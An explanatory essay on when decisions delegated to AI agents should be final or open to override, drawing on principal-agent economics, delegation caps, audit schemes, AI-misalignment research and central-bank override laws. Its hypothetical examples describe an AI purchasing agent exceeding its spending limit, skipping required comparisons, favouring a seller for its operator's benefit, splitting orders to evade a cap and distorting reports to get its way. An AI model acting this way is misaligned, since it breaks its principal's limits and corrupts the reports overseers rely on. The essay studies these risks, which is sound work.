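# Delegating decisions to AI agents: when they are final and when people may override them

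## What it means to delegate a decision and to override it

To delegate a decision is to let someone else make it on one's behalf. The party who delegates the decision is the principal, and the party who makes it is the agent. Shareholders delegate to managers, clients delegate to lawyers, and two companies in a dispute may let an arbitrator settle it. More recently, people have begun to delegate to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions for someone instead of only producing text. In each case, the principal has to choose whether to check every decision, accept every decision as final, or accept decisions unless a particular kind of defect is found.

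Suppose the purchasing manager at a water pump manufacturer lets an AI agent choose a foundry for steel castings and sign the order. Her goal is the lowest total cost with delivery within four weeks. Her rules are that the agent must compare quotes from at least three foundries and may not commit more than $20,000 on any one order. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls this kind of record a "mandate", which covers goals, scope, duration and limits, and which the principal creates and can revoke. On Monday the agent collects its quotes and signs an $18,000 order.

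Real purchasing departments have started by delegating changes to existing orders, a narrower decision than the choice of supplier. SourceDay (2026), a vendor of purchasing software, reported that its system could have automatically settled 597,000 changes proposed by suppliers. Customers let it settle 52,000 of them, just under 9%, with no person stepping in. These are the vendor's own figures. The buyers set the tolerances, such as a delivery delay of less than a week, and riskier changes go to a person.

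Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults and found that respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say. The pump firm has gone further by handing over the signing too.

### Before, during and after the act

A manager whose AI agent orders steel can review each order before it goes out. She can also watch the agent work and stop it if it starts asking for quotes on the wrong grade. Or she can leave it alone all week, read the signed orders on Friday, and cancel or replace any she cannot accept. Only canceling or replacing a signed order is an override, because the agent's decision has already taken effect.

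How easily a manager can override an agent's order depends on when they do it. The manager can simply discard a draft. By Friday, though, the foundry may have poured the metal, and the law and the contract determine whether it must accept a cancellation.

Approval in advance can give people less control than they expect, although it looks like the safest of these arrangements. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a 1997 distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (control over the decision in practice). Real authority tends to go to whoever controls the information. If the agent picks the three quotes that the manager sees and describes the trade-offs between them, her approval may give her very little control over the decision.

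Step-by-step approval is becoming less common in some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the AI developer's programming agent, let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace the user's approval by default on most plans. By contrast, in the survey behind PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers let AI agents look up information but not carry out any actions.

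Override also differs from revocation, which ends the agent's authority from then on. If the manager switches the agent off on Tuesday, Monday's order still stands, and the firm has to deal with it separately. An AI agent can also create other AI agents to help it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes giving each helper a credential derived from that of the agent that created it, so that one act of revocation reaches them all.

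Ratification is the opposite of overriding, because someone adopts an act they had reason to undo. Suppose the agent signs an order for $26,000 without the authority to do so, and the manager accepts it anyway because the price is excellent.

### Why the principal cannot simply check everything

Economists study this difficulty as the principal-agent problem. The agent knows things that the principal does not, the agent may pursue something other than what the principal wants, and watching the agent takes time or money. Without any one of these conditions, most of the problem would disappear. A manager who knew everything the agent knew could quickly spot a bad order, and one whose agent wanted exactly what she wants would have little reason to look. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the principal lacks information both before and after deployment. A firm can hardly tell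 in advance how well a general-purpose system will buy castings, and it may be unable to tell afterwards how well the system bought them.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 paper on the theory of the firm divides the costs of delegation into three kinds. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching the agent, and bonding costs are what the agent spends on giving the principal assurances. The residual loss is the damage that remains despite both. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D apply the same scheme to AI agents in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

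Spending less on checking the agent's orders can increase the residual loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent signs 200 orders a month and a proper check takes half an hour. Checking them all would take 100 hours, more than half of one buyer's working month, and use up much of the labour the firm meant to save. Checking none would save those hours, but the firm would bear the residual loss, including small overpayments on castings that nobody noticed.

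A human buyer's aims usually differ from the manager's because of self-interest, but an AI agent's can differ because of the instruction itself. The manager wrote "lowest total cost" and forgot to mention that she wants to keep two foundries in business in case one fails. An agent that pursues the written goal may send every order to the cheaper one. Kolt describes a general pattern in which a capable agent achieves goals that are easy to measure at the expense of those that are not. Computer scientists use the term "misalignment" for the difference between what the system pursues and what the principal wants.

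The word "agent" has a narrower meaning in law than in AI. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A legal agent is a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative 2006 summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other person consents, which software cannot do. A comment in the *Restatement*, which Kolt quotes, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it qualifies this with "at present", and some legal scholars think the position is outdated. *Law at the Speed of AI* still treats it as settled that an AI agent is not a legal agent.

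*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who authorises up to $100 for sending a document by courier, and a human agent who spends $150. If the overspend falls outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the principal the extra $50, but the principal could not collect that money from a program.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that delegation involves a transfer of accountability, but it is hard to see how accountability could be transferred to software. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that human operators take care partly because they foresee that the consequences may reach them later, whereas the consequences of an AI system's act fall on the people around it. If a firm's human buyer misbehaves, the firm can undo the order, sue the buyer or dismiss him.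 If the buyer is an AI agent, the firm can undo the order or withdraw the agent's authority, and perhaps pursue the company that supplied the software, so the rules for undoing orders matter more.

### Four grounds for undoing an order

A firm might accept an agent's orders without reviewing them but reserve the right to undo one if something specific has gone wrong. The same four defects recur as grounds for override in very different institutions, though their names vary.

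Fraud is one reason to override a decision. Suppose a foundry sends the agent a forged certificate for the strength of its steel, and the agent, following all its rules, relies on the certificate and places the order. The fault lies in the false information the agent was given. The agent's own records may look perfect, so the proof has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a laboratory that tests the casting.

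Bias is harder to see. A biased agent favours one class of supplier, say large foundries over small ones, for reasons unrelated to the manager's goal. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425. It buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a commercial arrangement with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A single order will seldom reveal this kind of bias, so the firm would probably need records of many orders, including the rejected quotes, to detect it.

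A procedural defect is simpler. The agent skipped the comparison of three quotes and went straight to last month's foundry, which is a defect even though that foundry may well have been the cheapest. Excess of authority is simpler still, at least when the limit is a number. For example, the agent signed for $26,000 when its limit was $20,000.

These grounds can overlap. An agent that leaves small foundries out of its comparison arguably shows both bias and a procedural defect. All four grounds depend on someone having said beforehand what the agent was supposed to do. For example, a firm can show that an agent exceeded its spending limit only if the firm had set one. Firms often have not given such instructions. MHL News' *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain* reports that when Gartner, a research company, surveyed chief procurement officers at large organisations, only 18% had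 fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve.

Where the rules do exist, a reviewer can check for many breaches using a record of what the agent did. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for software that bargains on a person's behalf, converts duties from agency law into events that can be checked in a log, such as taking a binding step without authority or revealing the principal's limit. It separately reports how often the software reached a deal, which doesn't measure whether it met any of those duties. Logs have limits, however, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* stresses that the principal sees only traces of the agent's state, which can differ from its true state.

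### Why "the decision was wrong" is a different complaint

Suppose that none of this happened. The agent compared three honest quotes, stayed under its limit and favoured nobody. It chose the foundry at $18,000. When the manager read the file on Friday, she would have paid $19,000 for one with a better delivery record. She thinks the agent made the wrong choice, and she may be right.

To establish that, she has to make the decision again, weighing price against reliability herself, which is the work the firm delegated. Lawyers call this merits review. In review on stated grounds, the reviewer checks only whether a listed defect occurred, and can often do so without an opinion about foundries. An order signed without the required comparison may still be the best available, and the agent can also choose poorly after following a flawless process. A bad result doesn't prove that the decision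 was bad either. If the foundry burns down in March, Monday's order may still have been sensible when it was placed. However, a very bad decision can be evidence of a defect. If the agent paid ten times the market price, the manager has good reason to look for fraud.

Merits review also creates uncertainty for the people an agent deals with. Riedl and Desai observe that if a principal could reject an authorised contract merely on second thoughts, sellers could not rely on agents and would stop dealing with them. A foundry can partly protect itself against a buyer's spending limit by asking what the limit is, but it has no comparable protection against a manager who might change her mind.

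The reviewer may be the one who is wrong. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this with AI models as reviewers. Each task had seven options, a fixed constraint, and one best option among those that satisfied the constraint. Ali planted the initial proposals and so knew which were right. A model reviewed each proposal, and Ali applied two rules to the same review. Under free override, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whatever the reason. Under the narrow rule, it did so only if the reviewer's record proved that the proposal broke the constraint and the replacement did not. A program checked the record against the task data.

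In one set of tasks, which involved choosing among policies, free override replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones, and it did so with both models Ali tried. The narrow rule made none of them worse, and when the original proposal had broken the constraint, it led to the best option as often as free override did.

The narrow rule forbids improving a proposal that satisfies the constraint but is not the best option (the pump firm's $18,000 order, if the manager is right about it). This hardly mattered on the policy tasks, because free override found the best option in only 2 of 96 such cases with one model and 6 with the other. But on a second set of tasks, choosing among portfolios of public projects, the narrow rule lowered the rate of best choices in these cases by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

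Which rule does better therefore depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Leave aside proposals that break the constraint. Let *b* be the percentage points that the narrow rule saves on correct proposals, and *c* the points that it gives up on second-best ones. If a share *p* of the proposals is correct, the narrow rule comes out ahead when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

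*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

For one model on the policy tasks, *b* was 88.5 and *c* was 2.1, so the narrow rule does better once more than 2.3% of the proposals are correct. For the other model on the portfolio tasks, *b* was 40.6 and *c* was 87.5, which puts the threshold at 68.3%.

Ali also gave the reviewers an explicit option to leave a proposal alone. One model then left all 48 correct proposals unchanged but also let 19 of 48 violations through. The other replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. This single-author preprint tested two small models on artificial tasks, so it cannot show how well a human purchasing manager would do. The inequality still applies to any reviewer because it depends only on *b* and *c*, but nobody has measured these for most human reviewers.

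Delegation raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is when a principal can reasonably accept an agent's decisions without reviewing them. The second is what should count as grounds for reopening an outcome once the principal has accepted decisions in this way. The pump firm might rightly answer the first question with "castings, up to $20,000 an order". It would still have to decide what to do if it discovered a forged certificate a year later, when the castings were already in its customers' pumps.

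## When it pays to let a better-informed agent decide

Economists have a standard model of a principal who could decide for herself but knows less than her agent. It grew out of work Bengt Holmström published in 1977 and 1984. The agent in the model is competent and stays within its authority, but it wants something slightly different from what the principal wants. The model leaves out fraud, broken procedure and every other ground for override.

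Suppose the pump firm's agent also chooses how many castings to order each month. The right number depends on sales forecasts and scrap rates that only the agent has studied, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The agent always prefers to order 200 more than that, perhaps because its instructions put too much weight on keeping the production line running. In the model, which measures orders in thousands, the right order is θ, uniform on 0 to 1, and the agent's favourite order is θ + *b*, with *b* = 0.2. If the firm orders *y*, the manager's loss is (*y* − θ)² and the agent's is (*y* − θ − *b*)². Because errors are squared, the loss from an order that is 200 castings off is four times the loss from one that is 100 off. The manager knows *b* but not θ, and she cannot pay the agent to be honest.

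The same model applies to human employees. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) treat *y* as the size of an investment and *b* as a manager's desire to use the owner's money to expand the business the manager controls.

### Four ways to settle the order

If the manager decides uninformed, she orders 500, the average. Her expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or 0.083.

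She could instead ask the agent for the right number and then decide. But if she took its answer at face value, the agent would add 200, and if she subtracted 200, it would add 400. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this ends. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the agent reveals only which of a few intervals θ lies in. With two intervals that meet at *a*, the manager orders the midpoint of whichever one the agent names, either *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. An agent that sees θ = *a* must be indifferent between those two orders, so its favourite has to lie halfway between them:

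*a* + *b* = ½[*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.2, the boundary is 0.1. The agent tells her only whether the right order is above or below 100 castings. She orders 550 if it is above and 50 if it is below. Each interval must be 4*b*, or 0.8, longer than the one before it, so a third would not fit. The expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061, modestly better than guessing.

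If the manager hands over the decision completely, each order uses all of the agent's information, but the agent's bias makes it 200 castings too large. Her loss is therefore always 0.2², or 0.040.

The last option is to let the agent order any number up to 800. When the right number is below 600, the agent orders the number it prefers and she loses 0.040 as before. When the right number is higher, the agent orders exactly 800, which is sometimes too many and sometimes too few. The first case adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to her expected loss and the second adds 0.005, for a total of 0.029.

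The ranking changes with the size of the bias. Each figure below is the manager's expected loss.

| Bias *b* | Manager decides uninformed | Manager decides on advice | Agent decides freely | Agent decides up to 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

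Advice becomes worthless once *b* reaches 0.25, because the boundary *a* has then fallen to zero. Free delegation still beats the manager's own guess until *b* is about 0.29. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. For example, a manager who already knew that the right order was between 480 and 520 would have little reason to delegate to an agent that always adds 200.

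### Why the best cap is 1 minus *b*

No order above 1,000 can be right, so the manager loses nothing by forbidding such orders. Some cap is therefore better than none. It is less obvious how far below 1,000 she should set it.

Suppose she set the cap at 900. The agent would hit it whenever the right order was above 700, and the right order would then average 850, so she should lower the cap. With a cap of 700, the agent would hit it whenever the right order was above 500. The right order would then average 750, so she should raise the cap. With a cap of 800, the agent would hit it whenever the right order was above 600, and the right order would then average exactly 800, so 800 is the best cap. Ball and Gao (2023) give the general form of this condition in *Benefiting from Bias*. The best cap is the decision the principal would make herself if she knew only that the agent had hit it.

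Calculus gives the same answer. For a cap *c*, the manager's expected loss is

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

The first term covers orders below the cap, and the second covers orders at the cap. The slope with respect to *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*. She doesn't need to set the cap at exactly this value, since caps of 700 and 900 give losses of 0.032 and 0.031. But a cap of 600 is no better than no cap.

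Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other binding rule, even one that uses chance, does better in this model. They credit the cap itself to a 1991 paper by Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano, while Ball and Gao credit Holmström.

In this model, the manager does worse by reviewing every order on its merits than by setting a cap. If she reads each proposed order and replaces it whenever she would prefer another, the agent's proposal is only advice. The agent expects to be cut back, so it exaggerates, and her loss is 0.061 instead of the 0.029 she would have under a cap. Goltsman and colleagues show that a neutral mediator who blurs the agent's reports before passing them on can reduce the loss to *b*(1 − *b*)/3, or 0.053, but that no non-binding procedure can reduce it further.

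The cap does better because it allows for the agent's bias in advance. Below 800, the agent has no reason to hide anything, because the firm will order what the agent asks for, although each of those orders includes 200 surplus castings. Above 800, the manager gives up on learning the exact number and settles for the average. She has to keep to the bargain. If the agent orders 500, she can work out that the right number was 300, and she will be tempted to cut the order. An agent that expects her to cut it will start to exaggerate again.

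In a milder form of review, the manager keeps only a veto and can refuse a proposal but not rewrite it. Dessein found that this too usually leaves the manager worse off than delegating would, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes this. In his model some proposals are simply bad, and an agent that faces a veto may not bother to submit them. If the veto deters those proposals, it beats delegation however much the manager's and agent's preferences differ. A firm whose agent sometimes proposes castings the firm doesn't need is closer to Marino's case than to Dessein's.

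### When the agent has to do the research

The result also depends on how common orders of different sizes are. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed in *Optimal delegation* that the principal should give the agent a range of permitted decisions when their preferences are close enough. Their 2004 draft describes an exception. If small orders are far more common than large ones and the bias is large enough, the manager should ignore the agent and fix the order at one number. Otherwise she would pay for padding on many small orders to learn about a few large ones.

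So far the agent has known the right number from the start. Often it has to do research to find out, which takes a buyer's time or an AI agent's computing time. Without that research, the agent would order 700, the amount it prefers on average. Ball and Gao show that if the bias is small, the best rule has a cap at the top and also a gap in the middle, which excludes orders close to the one an uninformed agent would choose. An agent that skipped the research must then pick an order it dislikes, which gives it a reason to do the research.

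They also conclude that, for a range of research costs, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. If the two agreed completely, forbidding the order the agent would prefer without research would also forbid the one she would prefer. With a small bias, she can forbid the agent's preferred order and still allow hers or something near it. The pump firm's requirement to compare three quotes is a more direct remedy for an agent that skips its research.

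### When the principal does not know the bias

A manager may have a fair idea of *b* for a buyer she has worked with for ten years, but she is less likely to have one for an AI agent her firm installed last month.

Suppose she thinks that *b* is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. The formula for the slope still works if the average of *b*² replaces *b*², and it puts the best cap at 0.776. That is slightly stricter than the 0.8 she would choose if she knew the bias was 0.2, because squaring gives the larger bias more weight. A cap can therefore still help when she is somewhat unsure of the bias's size, but not when she is wrong about its direction. If the agent turns out to want 200 castings too few, a cap of 800 has no effect, and her loss is back at 0.040. She would have needed a minimum order instead.

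In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) regard it as unrealistic to assume that an AI system's bias is known. They ask when a principal should delegate if she is unsure about both the agent's values and its abilities. In their framework, the answer depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, its alignment (how closely its goals match the principal's), and its reach (the range of problems and options available to it). An AI agent that can get quotes from forty foundries in an hour has more reach than a buyer who phones three.

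They begin with an agent that shares the principal's goals and differs from her only in what it believes. When should she be willing to let it make every decision, whatever that decision might be? The answer, which they take from a 2021 paper by Kevin Dorst and colleagues, is a condition called total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must expect it to be at least *t* as well. In symbols,

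E[*X* | the agent's expectation of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every *X* and every *t*.

Delegating can lose money if the agent is even slightly overconfident. Suppose that when the agent is 99% sure a foundry will deliver on time, the foundry does so 90% of the time. An order that earns $1,000 if it is on time and loses $2,000 if it is late is still worth placing, with an expected gain of $700. If a late delivery would instead lose $20,000, the agent expects to gain $790 and places the order, but the true expectation is a loss of $1,100. The manager can sensibly delegate the first kind of order without checking it and keep the second for herself.

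The condition is stricter still when the manager and the agent have different goals. Suppose the manager could learn exactly what the agent believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should delegate every decision only if, whatever she learned, the agent would share each of her strict preferences between two options. If she and the agent would rank even one pair of options differently, she would lose by delegating a decision between just those two. The proof assumes that the set of possible decisions is rich enough to include such a decision.

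The demand for near-perfect alignment is less alarming than it sounds, because it is strict mainly in requiring agreement in every case. A disagreement that would matter once in a million orders counts as much as one that matters daily. The agent that always wants 200 extra castings fails the test because it prefers 700 to 500 when 500 is right, yet letting it decide still cut the manager's expected loss by more than half.

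Restricting the kind of decision can make delegation safe even when the principal and agent still disagree. Herrmann and colleagues use the example of bets on rain. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent is too cautious, and estimates 60% on days when rain is certain and 40% on days when it is certain to stay dry. If a bet costs 0.50 and pays 1 when it rains, the agent buys it on every rainy day and no dry ones. If the bet costs 0.90, the agent refuses it even on rainy days, and a principal who had heard its 60% estimate would want to overrule it. But she would have refused that bet on her own too. At any price, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide on bets of this kind as by deciding alone.

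### A worked example with boxes

An agent's misalignment can outweigh the benefit of its better information. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Opening it gives the principal that amount, and leaving it shut gives her nothing. Deciding alone, she always opens it, for an expected gain of (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2.00.

The agent first sees one of the two amounts that are not in the box. An aligned agent then opens the box if the average of the remaining two amounts is positive. A misaligned agent adds a constant to its own payoff from opening. The constant is +4 in half of all cases, which makes the agent too eager to open the box, and −3 in the other half, which makes the agent too cautious.

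| Amount the agent sees | Average of the other two | Aligned agent | Agent with +4 | Agent with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | leaves shut | opens | leaves shut |
| Principal's expected payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The principal should delegate to the aligned agent but not to the misaligned one, which brings her 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2.00 she would get by deciding herself. The eager version of the misaligned agent ignores what it has seen and opens every box, as she would have done. The cautious version avoids the −5 but also passes up an 8.

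A constant between −1.5 and +1 would not have changed any of the agent's choices, and the principal would still have received 2.33. Misalignment hurts her only when it is large enough to change a decision. Whether a given amount matters depends on how close the decisions are, so an agent can be safe in one job and harmful in another with the same values.

Herrmann and colleagues report the wrong score for the misaligned agent. They subtract the payoffs the agent got right from those it got wrong, so a lower score is better. They report −0.917 for the agent and −2.0 for the principal. But the gains in their case-by-case table add up to 43/12, not the 32/12 in the text, which omits a 3 and an 8 from the numerator. The corrected score is −1.83. That is still worse than −2.0, so their conclusion stands, but the agent is much closer to being worth using than they reported.

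An agent's reach, meaning the options available to it, can change whether delegation pays even if its accuracy and alignment stay the same. In another example, the principal has access to three boxes, and the agent has access to those and two better ones. Both have the same beliefs and values. If each faces one of its available boxes at random, the principal expects to get 0.67, while the agent expects to get 1.90 for her. She could pay the agent a fee of 1 and still expect more than she would by acting herself. More reach can also do harm, because an AI agent that can sign contracts with forty foundries has more bad contracts available to it than a buyer who deals with three.

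Herrmann and his co-authors have not measured any of this in a real system. A firm can use their framework to see which quantities it would need to estimate, but for most AI agents nobody has good estimates of them.

### Checking only some reports

Another limitation of the four arrangements for ordering castings is that the manager can never find out the right number herself. If she could, at a cost of less than 0.029 on the model's scale, she would do better to investigate every order than to use the best cap. Few checks cost that little, but she could check only some of the orders.

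Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification analyzes contracts in which one party must pay to check what the other reports. Suppose a borrower's revenue is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The borrower knows the figure, but the lender must pay $5,000 for an audit to learn it. They agree on a repayment of $40,000. The lender audits only if the borrower claims it can't pay in full, and then takes whatever revenue it finds, up to $40,000.

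The borrower now has no reason to lie. Understating its revenue to avoid paying the $40,000 brings an audit that exposes the lie, and once it has paid, what it says about the rest of its revenue makes no difference. The lender audits in 40% of cases and spends $2,000 on average instead of $5,000. Townsend used this to explain why so many loans are plain debt, with an investigation only if the borrower defaults. He also showed that auditing at random is sometimes even cheaper.

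A purchasing manager could apply the same idea to prices. The agent may buy at or below last year's price without a check, but if it reports that it had to pay more because steel has gone up, the manager checks with the foundry. This concentrates checking on the reports a dishonest agent would have reason to make, but the manager has to know which reports those are. If the agent instead tended to buy cheap castings that crack, she would be checking the wrong orders.

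Checking of this kind works only if the lender really will carry out the audits. When the scheme works, every borrower who reports a shortfall is telling the truth, so each audit only confirms what the lender already believed. If the lender starts skipping audits for that reason, borrowers will soon start reporting false shortfalls.

### Agents that are less calculating, and orders that repeat

These results assume that the agent pursues its own goal perfectly. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems built on neural networks may not, and that their preferences can be inconsistent or change with context. Random errors make delegation less attractive. If the agent's orders had a random error with a standard deviation of about 210 castings on top of its bias of 200, free delegation would do no better than the manager's guess of 500.

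Advice, by contrast, works better when the agent lacks cunning. The loss of 0.061 arises because the agent exaggerates, expecting the manager to cut its figure. If an AI agent were biased in what it orders but reported the right number when asked, the manager could order that number and lose only the time spent asking. So the case for a cap over review depends on whether the agent distorts its reports to get its way. A firm could test this by asking its agent for figures the firm has already established independently.

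The audit scheme has a similar weakness. Townsend's borrower tells the truth because it foresees the audit and wants to avoid the consequences. Software that neither foresees the audit nor cares about the outcome will make as many false reports as before, and the manager will catch only those in the group she checks.

Most agents also make more than one decision, which the simple model doesn't account for. An agent trying to buy 1,100 castings can get around a cap on individual orders by ordering 800 and then 300. To have the calculated effect, the cap has to apply to the month's total.

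Repetition also lets the manager learn. If she knows that the right order averages 500 castings and the agent's free orders average 700, she can infer the bias without investigating any of them. After 25 orders, the average would still have a standard error of about 58 castings, so she could be fairly confident that the agent was ordering too many, but not by how much. Herrmann and colleagues propose that a principal could similarly learn whether to delegate at all, by trying both options repeatedly and moving towards the one that gives better results. In their early simulations, a standard learning algorithm usually settled on the right choice. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The pump firm can tolerate a few months of surplus castings while it learns about its agent, but it could not use trial and error to decide whether to close a factory.

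## Why a principal may limit its own power to override: central banks

The cap on the pump firm's orders works only if the agent believes the manager will not later cut orders that are under the cap. Governments have the same problem with central banks, which set interest rates and so influence inflation and, for a time, output and jobs. Several have deliberately made it awkward for themselves to overrule the bank.

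### The expectation does the harm

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the reason in a 1977 paper. When prices rise faster than people expected, labour is cheap for a while relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire and produce more. A government that controls interest rates is therefore tempted to cause a little surprise inflation. But workers and firms know this and build the inflation into wages beforehand, so it no longer surprises anyone.

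Suppose, for illustration, that output rises 1% above its normal level for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds expectations. The government wants zero inflation and output 2% above normal, and its loss is

π² + (*y* − 2)²,

where π is inflation and *y* is output relative to normal, both in percent. If everyone expected zero inflation, the government would choose 1%, which would cut its loss from 4 to 2. So nobody who understood the government would expect zero. If people expected 1%, it would choose 1.5%, and only when they expect 2% does it have no reason to go further. Inflation is then 2%, output is no higher than normal, and the loss is 8. A government that had no power to create inflation would have lost only 4.

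Putting a central bank in charge makes no difference if the government can overrule it at will. People will base their expectations on what the government would do and still expect 2% inflation, even if it never overrules the bank. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues add this problem to a standard modern model of the economy and find a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting.

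Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and leave that person alone. If the banker gives inflation four times as much weight as the government does, people expect inflation of only 0.5%, and the government's loss falls to 4.25. The drawback is that the banker does less to support output in a slump. If output drops by 10 points, the banker lets inflation rise to only 2.5%, while the government would have chosen about 6.3%.

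### An override that costs something

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) combines the conservative banker with an override that the government can use only by taking a loss. People form their expectations, a shock hits the economy, and the bank chooses its policy. The government then either accepts that policy or takes the loss and imposes its own. In an earlier version of the paper, the government dismisses the banker instead, but the threat works the same way.

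Suppose overriding the bank adds 4.5 to the government's loss. It also reduces the loss by twice the square of the gap between the bank's inflation rate and the one the government would choose, so the government will override only if the gap is more than 1.5 percentage points. In an ordinary year the gap is about 0.75 points. Overriding would then reduce the loss by only about 1.1, so the government leaves the bank's rate in place.

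In the slump, the gap would be almost 4 points and an override would gain about 28. The bank foresees this and would rather go part of the way than have the government impose 6.3%, so it raises inflation to about 4.8%, just enough to make an override not worthwhile. The government gets most of what it wanted without overriding.

People allow for this in their expectations, but only slightly if such slumps are rare. The figures below assume one slump of this size and one equally large boom in a hundred years.

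| Government's power to override | Expected inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 2.00% | 9.00 |
| At a cost of 4.5 | 0.52% | 5.38 |
| None | 0.50% | 5.61 |

The average gain over a bank that nobody can overrule is small because slumps are rare, but in the slump year the loss falls from 106 to 83.

If overriding cost less than about 1.1, the bank would have to give way in ordinary years too, and expected inflation would climb back towards 2%. If it cost more than about 28, the bank could ignore the government even in the slump. Lohmann showed more generally that the best cost is above zero but not prohibitive. Her model makes the strong assumption that this cost is fixed and known to everyone. A popular government may be able to overrule the bank much more easily than a weak one, and people setting wages can only guess at the difference.

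### How statutes set the cost

A statute can require a government to explain why it is overriding its central bank, publish the order or win a vote, but it cannot quantify the political damage an override would do. Britain's override power is in section 19, in Part II of the *Bank of England Act 1998*. Australia's is in section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, and New Zealand's is in section 125 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*.

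| | United Kingdom | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | Government and board fail to agree on whether a policy best serves the public | None stated |
| What the government decides | Directions on monetary policy | The policy itself | The bank's economic objective |
| Publication | Order goes before Parliament | Order and both sides' statements go before both Houses within 15 sitting days | Order goes on the legislation website and before the House |
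| Role of parliament | Order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it | No vote required | House may disallow the order |
| Duration | 3 months at most | No limit | 12 months at most, but extendable repeatedly |
| Use to date | Apparently none | None as of November 2024 | Apparently none |

Only the British law names anything like a ground for override. That ground is the state of the economy and, unlike fraud or excess of authority, it requires no defect in the bank's decision. The Treasury judges for itself whether the circumstances are extreme, although it must first consult the Governor of the Bank. Longer parliamentary breaks don't count toward the 28 days. While the order lasts, it suspends the Bank's statutory objectives, the first of which is price stability. The same Act excludes monetary policy from the Treasury's older, general power to give the Bank directions, so the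 Treasury cannot use that power to avoid the vote.

Australia's government may overrule the central bank's board simply because it thinks the policy is wrong, which makes section 11 a form of merits review. The procedure restrains the government. The Treasurer must first try to reach agreement with the board, and the board then puts its case in writing. If the government goes ahead, the Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy, and Parliament receives the board's objections along with the order.

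Under section 125, New Zealand's government can replace price stability with another objective, or add one, but the bank's committee still decides which interest rate serves it. The minister has a separate power to direct the bank to trade foreign currency, and may delay publishing such a direction. But the bank can refuse if it considers the direction inconsistent with its economic objective, and the minister can then compel it only through a section 125 order, which is public. The law thus keeps the minister from using a currency direction to avoid the public scrutiny of a section 125 order.

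New Zealand's politicians can also change what they ask of the bank without overriding it. In 2021 the government's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* order gave the committee new standing instructions that mentioned the government's policy on house prices. Parliament added an employment objective in 2018 and removed it in 2023.

### Australia's argument over an unused power

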